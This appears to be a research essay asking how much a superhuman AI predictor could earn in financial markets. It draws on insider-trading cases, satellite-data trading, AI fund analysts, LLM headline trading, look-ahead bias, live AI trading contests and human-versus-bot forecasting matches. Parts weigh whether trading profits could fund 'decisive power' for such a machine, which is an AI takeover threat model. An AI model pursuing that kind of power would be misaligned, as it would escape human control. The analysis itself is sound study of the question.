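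His answer matters more for trading than for planning. If a simple rule gives the best long-range forecast, other investors can follow it too, and their trades will already have put it into the price, so a predictor that found nothing better would earn nothing from it. But Bordalo and colleagues' evidence on growth forecasts suggests that investors do not always follow the simple rule. When they don't, a predictor could profit by following it more consistently than its competitors, without forecasting any better than the rule does.

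Critics also said the essay in effect assumes that people are already close to the best possible performance at long-range strategy. There may well be a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast, but humans have not necessarily reached it. A machine with no long-range advantage over people could still pursue its aims through a series of shorter plans where it has an advantage.

Barak and Edelman would probably agree about the shorter plans, at least for investing. They class picking next week's best-performing shares as a short-term goal, and they expect AI to excel at such goals. Their argument therefore gives optimists some support on mispricings that last for years, but almost none on errors that correct within days.

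*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* points out that for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead takes exponentially more measurements, because small initial errors keep growing. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every six months. Measurements a thousand times as precise would then extend the forecast's useful range by only five years, and measurements a million times as precise would extend it by ten. But even five extra years would be worth a great deal to an investor.

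The same paper gives reasons to doubt that people are near the limit. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a theory and the instruments to use it, so a subject that looks unpredictable can become predictable to someone better equipped. Superforecasters tripled their range, probably without weighing vastly more factors than other people. The paper also describes a professor who forecast how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. He was fairly accurate, except that unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government hesitated to close bad factories. Adding that hesitation to his model would have improved his next forecast.

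A predictor can correct itself in the same way and does not have to work out the whole future in advance. An expert chess player cannot calculate a win from the first move, but she beats weaker players by responding better as the game goes on. Likewise, a trader can revalue every company each month and change her positions when she learns something.

Her valuations do not have to be very good either. In the example with 500 companies, suppose her estimates of the gaps have a correlation of only 0.3 with the true gaps. If she trades on estimates of typical size, she earns about 2% a year on her positions instead of 6.8%. Raising the correlation to 0.6 doubles her profit, though she would still be badly wrong about many of the companies.

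## Traders who had information before the market

No real trader can value every company correctly, but some have known facts hours or weeks before everyone else. Their results are the closest thing to a test of what a superior predictor could earn. Evidence had already contradicted strong-form efficiency by 1970, so their profits are unsurprising. The useful questions are how much they made and what stopped them from making more.

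### Stolen earnings releases

Most US companies announce their quarterly earnings after the stock market closes. They send the press release through a newswire, a firm that distributes company news, and usually upload it several hours early. Between 2010 and 2015, hackers broke into the three largest newswires and sold unpublished releases to a ring of traders. The traders took positions in the afternoon, before the announcement, and closed them the next day.

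The SEC (2015), the US securities regulator, charged 32 defendants and put the illegal profits at more than $100 million. Prosecutors in the criminal case alleged at least $30 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue trader faces prison for using hacked press releases*. Even on the higher figure, the ring made only about $18 million a year. Kadan and Manela's estimate for all informed traders is 0.04% of market value a year, or about $8 billion when US shares were worth roughly $20 trillion, as they were at the time.

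The total was small partly because the ring was short of money. Most of its members were the hackers' relatives and friends, trading through personal brokerage accounts. The ring also used few of the releases it stole. The hackers took more than 100,000 press releases, SecureWorld reported, but the traders studied in Xie (2020), *The Signal Quality of Earnings Announcements*, acted on just over 1,000 earnings announcements. Many of the other releases were probably useless to a trader, but the ring also chose carefully, preferring shares that were easy to trade and news that would move the price a lot.

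If the $100 million came from about 1,000 announcements, the ring made roughly $100,000 on each. About 7,300 US earnings announcements a year went through these three newswires, so at that rate advance knowledge of all of them would have been worth about $730 million a year. This estimate may be too high, because the ring chose the best opportunities, or too low, because richer traders could have placed bigger bets. It would have to be hundreds of times too low for earnings news alone to fund anything like decisive power.

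### How much of the news reached prices early

Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2022), in *Price revelation from insider trading*, used the thefts to measure how much secret information gets into the price when a few people trade on it. Each company generally used one newswire, and the hackers gained and lost access to the newswires at different times. Akey and colleagues could compare a company's announcements when the hackers had access to its newswire with its announcements at other times.

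When earnings beat or miss analysts' forecasts, the share price normally rises or falls sharply overnight. For a surprise of a given size, this overnight move was about 15% smaller when the hackers had access, because the price had already moved part of the way the afternoon before. In a 2019 draft, Akey and colleagues reported that afternoon price moves predicted the coming surprise almost three times as strongly when the hackers had access. Morning moves predicted it no better than usual, which may be because companies often hadn't uploaded the release by then.

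The 15% is an average over all the announcements the hackers could have read, including those that nobody traded on. For announcements in the SEC's cases, Akey and colleagues put the figure as high as 50%. The two figures would agree if the ring traded on about three in ten exposed announcements and the price moved halfway each time. But the authorities probably chose cases in which the trading had left clear traces, so 50% is likely too high for a typical trade.

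This kind of leakage costs the thief less than one might expect. Suppose a share trades at $100 and will be worth $110 tomorrow, and steady buying raises the price to $105 by the close. The thief pays an average of $102.50 and makes $7.50 a share instead of $10. If the price rises only to $101.50, which is 15% of the gap, she makes $9.25.

Still, more money would not have helped her much in the cases where the price moved halfway. In Kyle's single-round model, a lone trader who has moved the price halfway to the asset's true value has nothing to gain by buying more. The ring could have earned more by trading on more announcements, or by putting more money into those where the price had barely moved.

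Traders outside the ring also contributed to these early price moves. In the few cases where Akey and colleagues could see the prosecuted traders' orders, total trading rose by more than those orders could explain. On exposed afternoons, professionals' trading also followed small investors' trading more closely than usual. Akey and colleagues concluded that professionals had noticed the unusual activity and traded in the same direction. Their test measured how much the professionals traded, not whether they bought or sold, so the direction is partly a guess. If the guess is right, people who know only that somebody is buying can capture part of the value of a trader's secret.

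Dealers also responded by charging more to trade. Ahern's patient insiders had largely avoided that response. The newswire traders could not spread out their orders because they had only a few hours before their information became public. A predictor that worked out a company's earnings a month ahead would have plenty of time to spread out its orders.

### High returns on small accounts

The Russian businessman Vladislav Klyushin and his associates ran a similar scheme from 2018 to 2020, trading on earnings reports stolen from firms that help companies file them with the SEC. US prosecutors said the group made roughly $90 million, about ten times what it had put in, while the US stock market rose by about a quarter.

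No mutual fund comes close to that return, but the group started with only about $9 million. It could not have turned $9 billion into $90 billion, because its own orders would have corrected each company's share price long before it had invested the money.

Much smaller operations can also be profitable. In 2024, US authorities charged a London man with hacking executives' email at five or more companies and trading before those companies reported earnings. He allegedly made millions (Gerut, 2024, *A UK man allegedly used genealogy sites to hack execs’ email accounts*).

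We know about all these people because they got caught, and it is hard to say which way that biases the record. The SEC developed software to detect suspicious price moves before announcements, so it is more likely to find traders who bet heavily and often. But a careful thief who made far more than $100 million might never appear in a court document. A predictor that used only lawful information would not need to hide from the SEC, though it would still benefit from hiding its orders from competitors.

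### Trading on tomorrow's front page

Xie found that the newswire traders made large profits overall but had only mixed success on individual announcements, even though they saw the press releases before the market did. They still had to predict how the price would react to the news. They tried to reduce the risk of being wrong by favoring releases in which the numbers and the wording were both favorable or both unfavorable.

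Hindustan Times' *Why macro trading is hard* gives the example of Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union. Someone who knew the result early could have made money by betting against the pound, which fell from $1.50 to less than $1.30 within a fortnight. But an index of medium-sized British companies fell for only two trading days and then rose for a couple of years. A trader who foresaw the vote and bet against those shares would have lost money unless she got out almost at once.

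Victor Haghani, James White and their colleagues at the investment firm Elm Wealth studied this problem in a controlled experiment, described in *When a Crystal Ball Isn’t Enough to Make You Rich* (2024). They gave $50 each to 118 young adults trained in finance and showed them the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day before publication, with market prices blacked out. The players could bet on US shares and 30-year government bonds rising or falling, with positions of up to 50 times their money. The game covered 15 days between 2008 and 2022, most of which had employment figures or news from the Federal Reserve.

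The players predicted the direction correctly on 51.5% of about 2,000 bets. They gained 3.2% on average, and 16% of them went bust. They were right on 56% of their bond bets but only 48% of their share bets, and they bet more often on shares.

They also bet far too much. On about 30% of the days they traded, they held positions worth more than 20 times their money, so a 5% move against them would have wiped them out. They did not bet more when they were more likely to be right.

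Elm Wealth also invited five very successful professional traders to play. They got 63% of their calls right and gained 130% on average, with a median gain of 60%, and none lost money. They skipped about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily when they felt confident. Five people are a small and highly selected sample, but the difference is large, and both groups had the same information. Anyone who looked only at the ordinary traders' failures would have badly underestimated what could be done with tomorrow's news.

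The game also shows how far the professionals were from the maximum. Six people replayed the online version until they had learned every price move, then bet the limit each time, and their money grew 70,575-fold. Nearly all of that growth came from borrowing. With half their money in each market and no debt, the same perfect calls would have earned them 19% over the 15 days. Nobody knows how much better than the professionals a more skilled reader of front pages could have done, because some of the price moves may have been unrelated to the news on the page.

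Elm Wealth acknowledges two reasons for caution about the poor scores of the 118. People may play differently with $50 than with their savings, and they might have done much better with news about individual companies, which the newswire thieves had. However, the game was easier than it looks, because the pages contained hints about the prices that the experimenters had blacked out. For example, journalists sometimes call an employment report weak because of how bonds reacted to it.

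### AI models with the same front page

In 2026 the same firm, Elm Wealth, repeated the experiment with four AI models, each playing the game ten times with an imaginary $1 million. *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) gives results for standard versions and, for three of the four models, versions that reason for longer.

| Model | Correct calls, standard | Average final wealth, standard | Correct calls, longer reasoning | Average final wealth, longer reasoning |
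|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 60.7% | $2.59 million | 67.9% | $3.34 million |
| ChatGPT | 54.3% | $1.47 million | 62.6% | $2.76 million |
| Grok | 48.8% | $0.97 million | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini | 42.3% | $0.49 million | 55.3% | $0.53 million |

The better models were about as good as the five professionals at predicting direction, but they all bet too much. With longer reasoning, Gemini was right more often than wrong but still lost almost half its money, because its positions averaged about 15 times its wealth in shares and 18 times in bonds.

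When Elm Wealth had the four models bet on a biased coin, they all gave excellent answers based on the logarithmic rule for how much to stake, but they failed to apply the rule to shares and bonds. So a machine that forecasts well may still bet badly. Elm Wealth corrected the fault fairly easily by telling the models to read its founders' book on the subject before playing. Gemini then cut its positions to three to four times its wealth and finished with $1.30 million, although its forecasts were only slightly more accurate than before.

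Look-ahead bias may have inflated the models' scores, because all 15 days were in 2022 or earlier and their training data could have covered them. Elm Wealth told the models not to use market data and checked every model's written reasoning except Grok's, but a model can use remembered data without mentioning it. However, a model that remembered the prices should have scored far above 68%, and Gemini's standard version did worse than chance.

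The test was also small. Each model played ten times, but always on the same days, so it had only 30 different bets. Random guessing would get at least 20 of 30 right about one time in twenty. The results are a reasonable sign that current models can read economic news as well as good professionals, but we can learn very little from them about a predictor far above both.

### Counting cars from space

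A predictor could work out a company's results without stealing them, for example from satellite images of a retailer's car parks, since full car parks suggest good sales. In *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*, Katona, Painter and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when satellite coverage of major retailers became available to investors who could pay for it.

Those investors could trade profitably before the retailers' quarterly reports, especially by short selling (betting that a share price will fall) when a company was about to announce bad news. Katona and colleagues found that, around the reports of the retailers covered, short sellers' trades became better informed, individual investors' purchases became less well informed, and the shares became harder to trade. Individual investors tended to be on the losing side.

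Trading on satellite images is better evidence about a superior predictor than the thefts are. The buyers of the images broke no law and had only an estimate of sales, not the actual results, yet they made money from facts visible from above. Quartz reported that the opportunity still existed after the data had been on sale for eight years, but expected it to fade as the research became known and new companies made satellite images cheaper.

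Some of the apparent gain from trading these shares may be fair compensation for risk. *Is Information Risk Priced?* uses cloud cover, which blocks the satellites' view, to measure how unequal investors' information about a retailer is. It found that shares in retailers with a higher score on this measure earned higher returns afterwards, and that the weather itself did not explain the result. Investors may demand a higher return on a share when they might be trading against someone who has seen satellite images of the retailer's car parks.

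### What a predictor would still have to buy or steal

Greater intelligence would not have replaced the photographs. Anyone can count the cars outside one shop, but counting them at a thousand shops every week requires paying for photographs or people. A better predictor could get more out of the photographs once it had them, by allowing for local holidays and bad weather and by comparing the counts with prices on the retailer's website and with its suppliers' reports.

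Other facts leave no outside trace until the company announces them. A retailer's profit depends partly on how much unsold stock its managers write off, which they may decide in a meeting only a week before the announcement. A predictor could estimate the write-off from past behavior, whereas the newswire thieves could read the actual figure. The profits of people who stole such facts therefore include money that no predictor could have earned by reasoning from public evidence.

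A different drawback of buying private data is that the seller can also sell it to others. Rivals with the same data quickly compete the profit away, and a seller who knows what the data are worth can charge most of that value. The predictor would gain most from data that others had not thought to buy, or from shared data that only it could interpret well. Pessimists can reasonably expect a superhuman predictor to find many such cases, although nobody has measured how many exist.

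A forecaster also has a large advantage over a thief because she has more time to trade. In Kyle's model, an informed trader's profit is proportional to the typical size of the noise traders' net order. If their orders are independent from day to day, that size grows with the square root of the time she has to trade. The newswire thief had about half a trading day. A forecaster who works out the result 20 trading days ahead has 40 times as long, so she can hide orders about 6.3 times as large.

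If her forecast has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, she can expect to make about three times as much as the thief, who knows the answer for certain. A correlation of 0.16 would be enough to match him. This assumes that no rival reaches the same forecast during those 20 days, which give rivals much more time than an afternoon would.

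## Machines that read public information for investors

A forecaster who works from public evidence can profit only if prices don't already reflect it. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) looked for such evidence by comparing the wording of US companies' quarterly and annual reports with that of earlier ones. Companies mostly repeat themselves from year to year, so a rewritten passage often means that something has changed. A portfolio that bought the companies that kept their wording and shorted those that changed it earned an excess return of up to 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year. The changes also helped predict later earnings, news announcements and bankruptcies.

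Everyone could read the reworded reports when companies filed them, but prices didn't react then. The difference in returns appeared over the following months. The newswire thieves, by contrast, made money by reading press releases before publication, and prices jumped once everyone else could read them. The delay with the reworded reports is called slow adjustment, which happens when the price doesn't yet reflect a public fact because too few investors have worked out what it means.

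Compensation for risk is an unlikely explanation, because investors should demand a higher return from companies heading for trouble, and these shares earned a lower one. But the 22% comes from the best version of the strategy, and a trader would also have to pay to borrow the shares she bet against.

Comparing a company's annual report with the previous year's is easy for one company but very tedious for all of them. Suppose 4,000 companies each file a report of 50,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 13,000 hours, or nearly seven working years, to read one year's reports once. A program can compare them all with the previous year's in an afternoon. So the prices left out usable information, as pessimists claim, but probably because human readers lacked the time to find it. This is much weaker evidence about what they miss for lack of intelligence.

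### An AI analyst for mutual funds

Ed deHaan, Chanseok Lee, Miao Liu and Suzie Noh tried to measure how much money fund managers lose by leaving such work undone. Their study, *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information*, gave real funds an "AI analyst", a random forest that averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts companies by a series of simple tests. According to CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025), the researchers retrained it every year on all data since 1980. It used 170 public inputs, including interest rates, credit ratings, analysts' forecasts and the tone of companies' filings and earnings calls.

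They then applied it to 3,337 US share funds that operated between 1990 and 2020. Walsh (2025), in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*, describes the procedure:

1. At the start of each quarter, the program sorted shares into ten groups by expected performance.
2. Where it could, it replaced a fund's weaker holdings with similar shares from a better group.
3. It sold the worst holdings and put the money in an index fund.
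4. At the end of the quarter, the researchers recorded the gain, returned the fund to its real holdings and started again.

The program kept each fund's level of risk and number of shares roughly as they were, but replaced about half of the portfolio every quarter. The managers had beaten their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million a quarter. The program added $17.1 million a quarter on top of that, and did better than 93% of the managers over the lifetimes of their funds. DeHaan told Walsh that the team spent a year looking for a mistake and found none.

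The program relied mostly on simple inputs, such as a company's size and how much its shares traded, and got its advantage by combining them well. DeHaan and his colleagues argue that any fund could have hired enough analysts to do the same. None did, which they say suggests that it would have cost at least $17.1 million a quarter. Investors paid the average fund only $3.6 million a quarter in fees.

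This argument assumes that managers knew what the extra analysis would earn. They could hardly have known for the first third of the period, because Leo Breiman didn't publish the random forest in its standard form until 2001. By Timmermann and Granger's definition, a rule that needed a random forest is not evidence that the market of 1990 was inefficient. The researchers could also choose their 170 inputs with decades of hindsight about which kinds of data are useful. Still, the study shows fairly well what happens when someone brings a much better tool to a market where no one has used it, which is the situation pessimists have in mind.

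Some of the gain came from avoiding bad shares rather than finding good ones. When the researchers let the program choose whole portfolios, it put an average of 42% of the money in index funds (McKenna, 2025, *This Stanford professor built a ‘Terminator’ AI fund manager*).

The gains also can't be added up across funds, because each trial improved one fund and left every other trader unchanged. If 1,000 funds had each gained $17.1 million a quarter, they would have taken $68 billion a year from other investors. That is more than three times the $20 billion that Kadan and Manela's estimate implies for all informed traders in a $50 trillion market. US shares were worth far less than $50 trillion at the time. Noh thinks "much of the advantage would go away" if every investor used the tool.

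### Headlines that take two days to reach prices

Language models can read text without anyone first turning it into numbers. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked GPT-4 whether each of about 159,000 headlines was good or bad news for a company's shares. The headlines covered 4,123 US companies and ran from October 2021, just after the model's training data ended, to May 2024.

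One headline reported that the insurer Cigna had given up trying to buy its rival Humana and would buy back its own shares instead. A commercial scoring tool rated this good news for Humana. GPT-4 rated it bad news, because Humana's shareholders could no longer expect a buyer to pay them more than the market price.

Most of the headlines appeared while the market was closed. By the time it opened, shares with good scores had risen by an average of 1.27% and shares with bad scores had fallen by 1.79%. Only someone who had the headline in advance could have earned that difference of 3.06 percentage points. A trader who bought the first group and bet against the second at the opening price gained another 0.34% by the close and 0.19% the next day, after which the scores had no predictive value. About 85% of the price response predicted by GPT-4's scores was therefore over before anyone could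 trade on it, and the rest took two days.

The delayed price reaction was mostly in small companies and to bad news. The next day's return was higher after a good score than after a bad one, by about 0.98 percentage points for the smallest companies and 0.17 points for the rest. Bets against shares with bad news earned 0.26 points of the 0.34% daily return. In the largest third of companies, bad news had no delayed effect.

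The subject of the news mattered too. Prices reacted at once to earnings reports, clinical trials and partnerships between companies, but slowly to trades by company insiders, dividend announcements and presentations at healthcare conferences. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that the second group is harder to interpret, or that fewer traders can correct the price. Small companies attract fewer professionals, and betting against a share costs more than buying it.

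Trading costs would have taken most of the profit. The strategy replaced nearly its whole portfolio every day, and its total return over the period depended on what each purchase and later sale cost together:

| Cost per round trip | Total return, October 2021 to May 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | about 700% |
| 0.05% | over 300% |
| 0.10% | over 100% |
| 0.20% | a loss |

By Jensen's definition, the market was inefficient for a dealer with very low costs but efficient for nearly everyone else. The strategy also could not absorb much money. On an average day it bet against about 20 companies. A trader who put $100,000 into each of those bets would have made about $1.3 million a year before costs, and she could not have bet much more on small companies without moving their prices.

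Trading strategies based on better language models earned more. Those based on older and smaller models, such as GPT-2, lost money even before trading costs. The GPT-3.5 strategy earned 0.29% a day, only slightly less than the GPT-4 strategy, but its profits were much less reliable because it found fewer shares to bet against. GPT-4's lead was largest on news that takes some reasoning to interpret, such as insiders' share dealings, and close to zero on dividend news. This is some of the most direct evidence that interpreting news better raises trading profits, though even GPT-4 was hardly better than a good analyst at judging a headline, and its advantage was that it could read all 159,000 of them.

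A superhuman reader of headlines would be competing for the 15% of the price response to news that comes after publication. Most of the potential profit is in the other 85%, which would be available to a machine that could predict the news itself.

### Falling returns as language models spread

Lopez-Lira and Tang measured the strategy's performance by its Sharpe ratio, the average annual excess return divided by the standard deviation of that return. A higher ratio means more return for the risk taken. The strategy's ratio fell in every period.

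| Period | Sharpe ratio before costs | Models released |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | |
| 2022 | 3.68 | GPT-3.5 in March, ChatGPT in November |
| 2023 | 2.33 | GPT-4 in March |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | |

This is the best evidence available on whether markets become more efficient as traders become more capable. If traders with language models caused the decline, then prices in 2021 left out information that better readers could use, and the inference in the optimist argument, from the failures of human professionals to prices being near the limit of prediction, is wrong. It would also mean that such profits don't last once everyone can rent the same model. GPT-4's users were in the position of the ten perfectly informed traders who compete their profits away, but someone with a predictor that nobody else had would not face that competition.

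The timing only partly fits this explanation. More than half of the fall came between the end of 2021 and 2022, but ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022. Lopez-Lira and Tang cite evidence that hedge funds and other investment firms rapidly adopted generative AI during 2022, but they accept that changing market conditions may have contributed.

The figures are also imprecise. A Sharpe ratio is typically off by about 1 when measured over one year, and by about 1.5 when measured over five months. So the drop from 2022 to 2024 could easily be chance, although a trend fitted through all four periods is just significant at the usual 5% level.

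Funds that trade real money show a similar decline over a longer period. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, identified hedge funds whose own strategy descriptions mention AI techniques for predicting prices. Before 2017, these funds beat other hedge funds by about 0.5% a month. In later years, the difference was not distinguishable from zero, even for the first funds to adopt AI (results summarized in NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*, 2026).

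The AI funds' returns were less alike than those of other funds, with an average correlation of 0.021 compared with 0.124, which suggests that crowding into the same trades was not the explanation. The AI funds also held only about $12 billion in 2024, hardly enough to have eliminated the market's pricing errors by themselves. Perhaps their competitors improved, including firms that use machine learning without advertising it.

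*Generative AI and Asset Management* finds that hedge funds that relied more on generative AI earned better returns. It estimates each fund's reliance from how well ChatGPT's scores explain changes in the fund's holdings, so it can't distinguish funds that used ChatGPT from funds whose analysts reached the same conclusions.

Better reading machines may even make some prices less accurate. Huang and You (2026) point out that an investor who can predict next quarter's earnings profits quickly and at fairly low risk, while one who can predict earnings two years ahead is exposed to many shocks before she profits. If AI makes short-term information easier to process, fund managers have a reason to give less attention to long-term analysis. Pricing errors that last for years might then grow, even as those that last for days disappear.

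### Models that already know what happened

The main objection to this research is look-ahead bias. A model that correctly rates a February 2020 headline about an airline may be relying on training data from later in the pandemic.

In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Mingyin Zhu asked a language model for particular past values of economic and financial data. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports that the model often reproduced values from before the end of its training data almost exactly. Telling it to ignore anything after a certain date didn't prevent this, and neither did hiding identifying details in the question.

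The simplest remedy is to test a model only on events after its training data ends, as Lopez-Lira and Tang did with their headlines. This leaves each model with a short test period, and newer models have shorter ones. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's test, profits were highest in the first three months after the training data ended and fell from then on, as we would expect if a small amount of text from after the cutoff had slipped into GPT-4's training. To check for this, they compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 over time. GPT-4 did better in the later part of the period, where leaked text would have helped it least, so leakage is probably not the main reason for the decline.

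Another remedy is to train a model only on text that existed at the time. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), Songrun He and three colleagues built a series of models, each trained on text up to a different date. They used the models to predict the next day's share returns from news and obtained Sharpe ratios close to those of a much larger ordinary model, so they concluded that look-ahead bias was modest in this task. That makes sense for short-range predictions, because few models will have memorized what one company's shares did on one particular day. Memory should help far more in predicting, for example, which companies will do well over the next five years.

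Researchers have also built trading tests that try to stop models from using knowledge of later events, and the models do poorly in them. *From Knowing to Doing (2026)* had language models trade the 300 shares of a leading Chinese index, with identifying details disguised. The researchers checked the disguise by having ten "attackers" try to see through it. They separated each model's return into the parts that came from the market as a whole, from holding a certain type of share, and from choosing individual shares well. The first two explained most of the returns. One model's skill at choosing shares was about zero, and the others' was negative.

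*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reports a similar result in its title. Beta is the return a trader gets just from moving with the market. The test releases headlines minute by minute, as investors received them, and covers the largest US companies, where Lopez-Lira and Tang had found the least delay. The paper also cites *Profit Mirage*, a study in which back-tested profits disappeared once the test went beyond the models' training data. By contrast, *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) reports that an AI agent's assessments of current conditions did predict share returns.

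### Trading in live markets

Testing a model on a live market rules out look-ahead bias, because its training data can't include future prices. The best-known live trial is Alpha Arena, run by the research firm Nof1. In October 2025, Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for 17 days without human help, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. Alibaba's Qwen gained 22.3% and DeepSeek gained 4.9%. The other four lost between 31% (Claude) and 63% (GPT-5), according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. The six models' combined $60,000 fell to about $43,000.

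Luck could easily explain who won. If six traders had no skill and each one's return over the period had a standard deviation of 20%, a cautious figure given the size of the losses, the best of the six would still have a better than even chance of gaining at least 22%. Asianet Newsable reports that Nof1 itself warned that the results "may be the result of luck". The models received market data but no news, so the trial did not test the kind of reading that language models do best. Like the AI traders modeled in *The Limits of AI Trading*, they had no private signal and had to judge value from prices.

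In the next round, the models traded US shares for two weeks in four separate competitions. A new version of Grok gained an average of 12% and made money in all four, according to ForkLog's *AI model Grok 4.2 wins Alpha Arena trading tournament*. A new version of GPT, the worst performer in the first round, came second. The four competitions covered the same two weeks, so one lucky view of the market could have made money in all of them.

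The University of Hong Kong's business school ran a longer trial, in which AI agents traded currencies for six weeks (*Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*). Results ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek (*Testing AI in the Real World*). Qwen had also won the first Alpha Arena, but DeepSeek fell from second place there to last. Agents that traded more often or took greater risks did not reliably earn more.

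Other live trials suggest that trading results depend on more than the model's capability. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) had models trade US shares and bet on the prediction market Polymarket, and found that models with higher scores on general tests did not tend to trade better. *When Agents Trade* (2025) ran different models inside four trading programs, each with its own approach to risk and memory, and found that the choice of program affected results more than the choice of model.

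Longer trials would help. Even a trader that matched GPT-4's Sharpe ratio of 2.97 with headlines would need about five months to have an even chance of passing the usual statistical test. To have the same chance in 17 days, a trader would need a ratio of about 9. But ThinkAdvisor (2026) notes that trading arenas tend to be short, perhaps because the models mostly lose money, and that many of the organizers are startups promoting other products.

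## Forecasting contests between people and machines

Trading results mix skill at predicting with skill at betting, and Elm Wealth's AI players were much better at predicting than at deciding how much to stake. Forecasting contests measure prediction alone, because entrants only give probabilities for questions that nobody can answer yet. If the best people are already close to the limit of prediction, machines should catch up with them and then stop improving, but if people are far from that limit, better machines should pass them and keep improving.

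### How forecasts are scored

Many contests use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 70% chance that a government will fall by June. She scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it falls and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it survives. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

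Even a perfect forecaster will score above zero on average when the future is uncertain. Let p be the best probability that anyone could work out from obtainable data, and q the probability the forecaster gives. Her expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If p is the best possible forecast, a forecaster's expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is irreducible, plus a penalty for her own error. When p is 70%, nobody can expect to score better than 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% is off by ten percentage points, but she expects to score 0.22, which is less than 5% worse.

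A forecasting contest measures only each forecaster's total error. If a forecaster averages 0.12, almost all of that could come from irreducible uncertainty or almost all from her own mistakes, so her score alone can't show how much better another predictor could do.

### The irreducible-error prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that there are few real-world tasks where AI can far outperform people, as it has in chess. In many other areas, they expect irreducible error to be high and human performance to be "essentially near that limit." Scott Alexander quotes the prediction at length on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

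They named two such areas, persuasion and forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at either, especially humans working in teams with simple automated tools. Because they wrote "meaningfully", a small AI lead would be consistent with their prediction.

If Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is right, optimists gain some of the evidence about irreducible error that their argument has lacked, at least for events like elections that move prices. Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, but he wrote that he had thought about this prediction longer than any of their others and had not found a decisive refutation.

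### Professional forecasters against bots

Until 2026, the contests gave no reason to doubt that the best human forecasters were ahead of AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that superforecasters still did better than every model. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would not pass its professional forecasters until mid-2027.

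Those projections were for standard models with a standard prompt. Metaculus also runs matches between a team of Pros and a team of the best bots, which are AI programs that other developers built specially for forecasting. Wilson (2026) analyzed the spring 2026 match in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Ten Pros and ten bots answered the same 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus picked the ten bots by their results on other questions, and the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

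Metaculus scores these matches by comparing the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 41% instead of 50%. Zero means that the teams did equally well. Metaculus and Wilson report these results:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
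|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the summer result and the p-value from which its interval is estimated. The intervals for mid-2025 and spring 2026 are far apart, so the bots clearly improved between those two seasons. The further gain in the summer could easily be due to chance.

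Individual bots did worse than the team. Metaculus reported that nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in the spring. In the summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. Combining forecasts lets the bots' separate mistakes partly cancel out, but this helps only if the bots are good. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.

### ForecastBench and the price in the question

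The other main contest is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half its questions are generated automatically from data series, such as share prices and interest rates. The other half come from forecasting platforms, including Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, and are about events that often have no close precedent.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on the platform questions. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time.

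The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems answered later questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the difference. The institute cautioned that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It also said that the institute's results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome. But the objection matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was mainly about teams. The Pros in the Metaculus matches are a team only in the sense that Metaculus combines their forecasts.

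Good Judgment also asked whether the AI systems were really forecasting. ForecastBench includes a recent market price with each platform question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. A model can score well by repeating the price, but a forecast that matches the price gives a trader no reason to trade.

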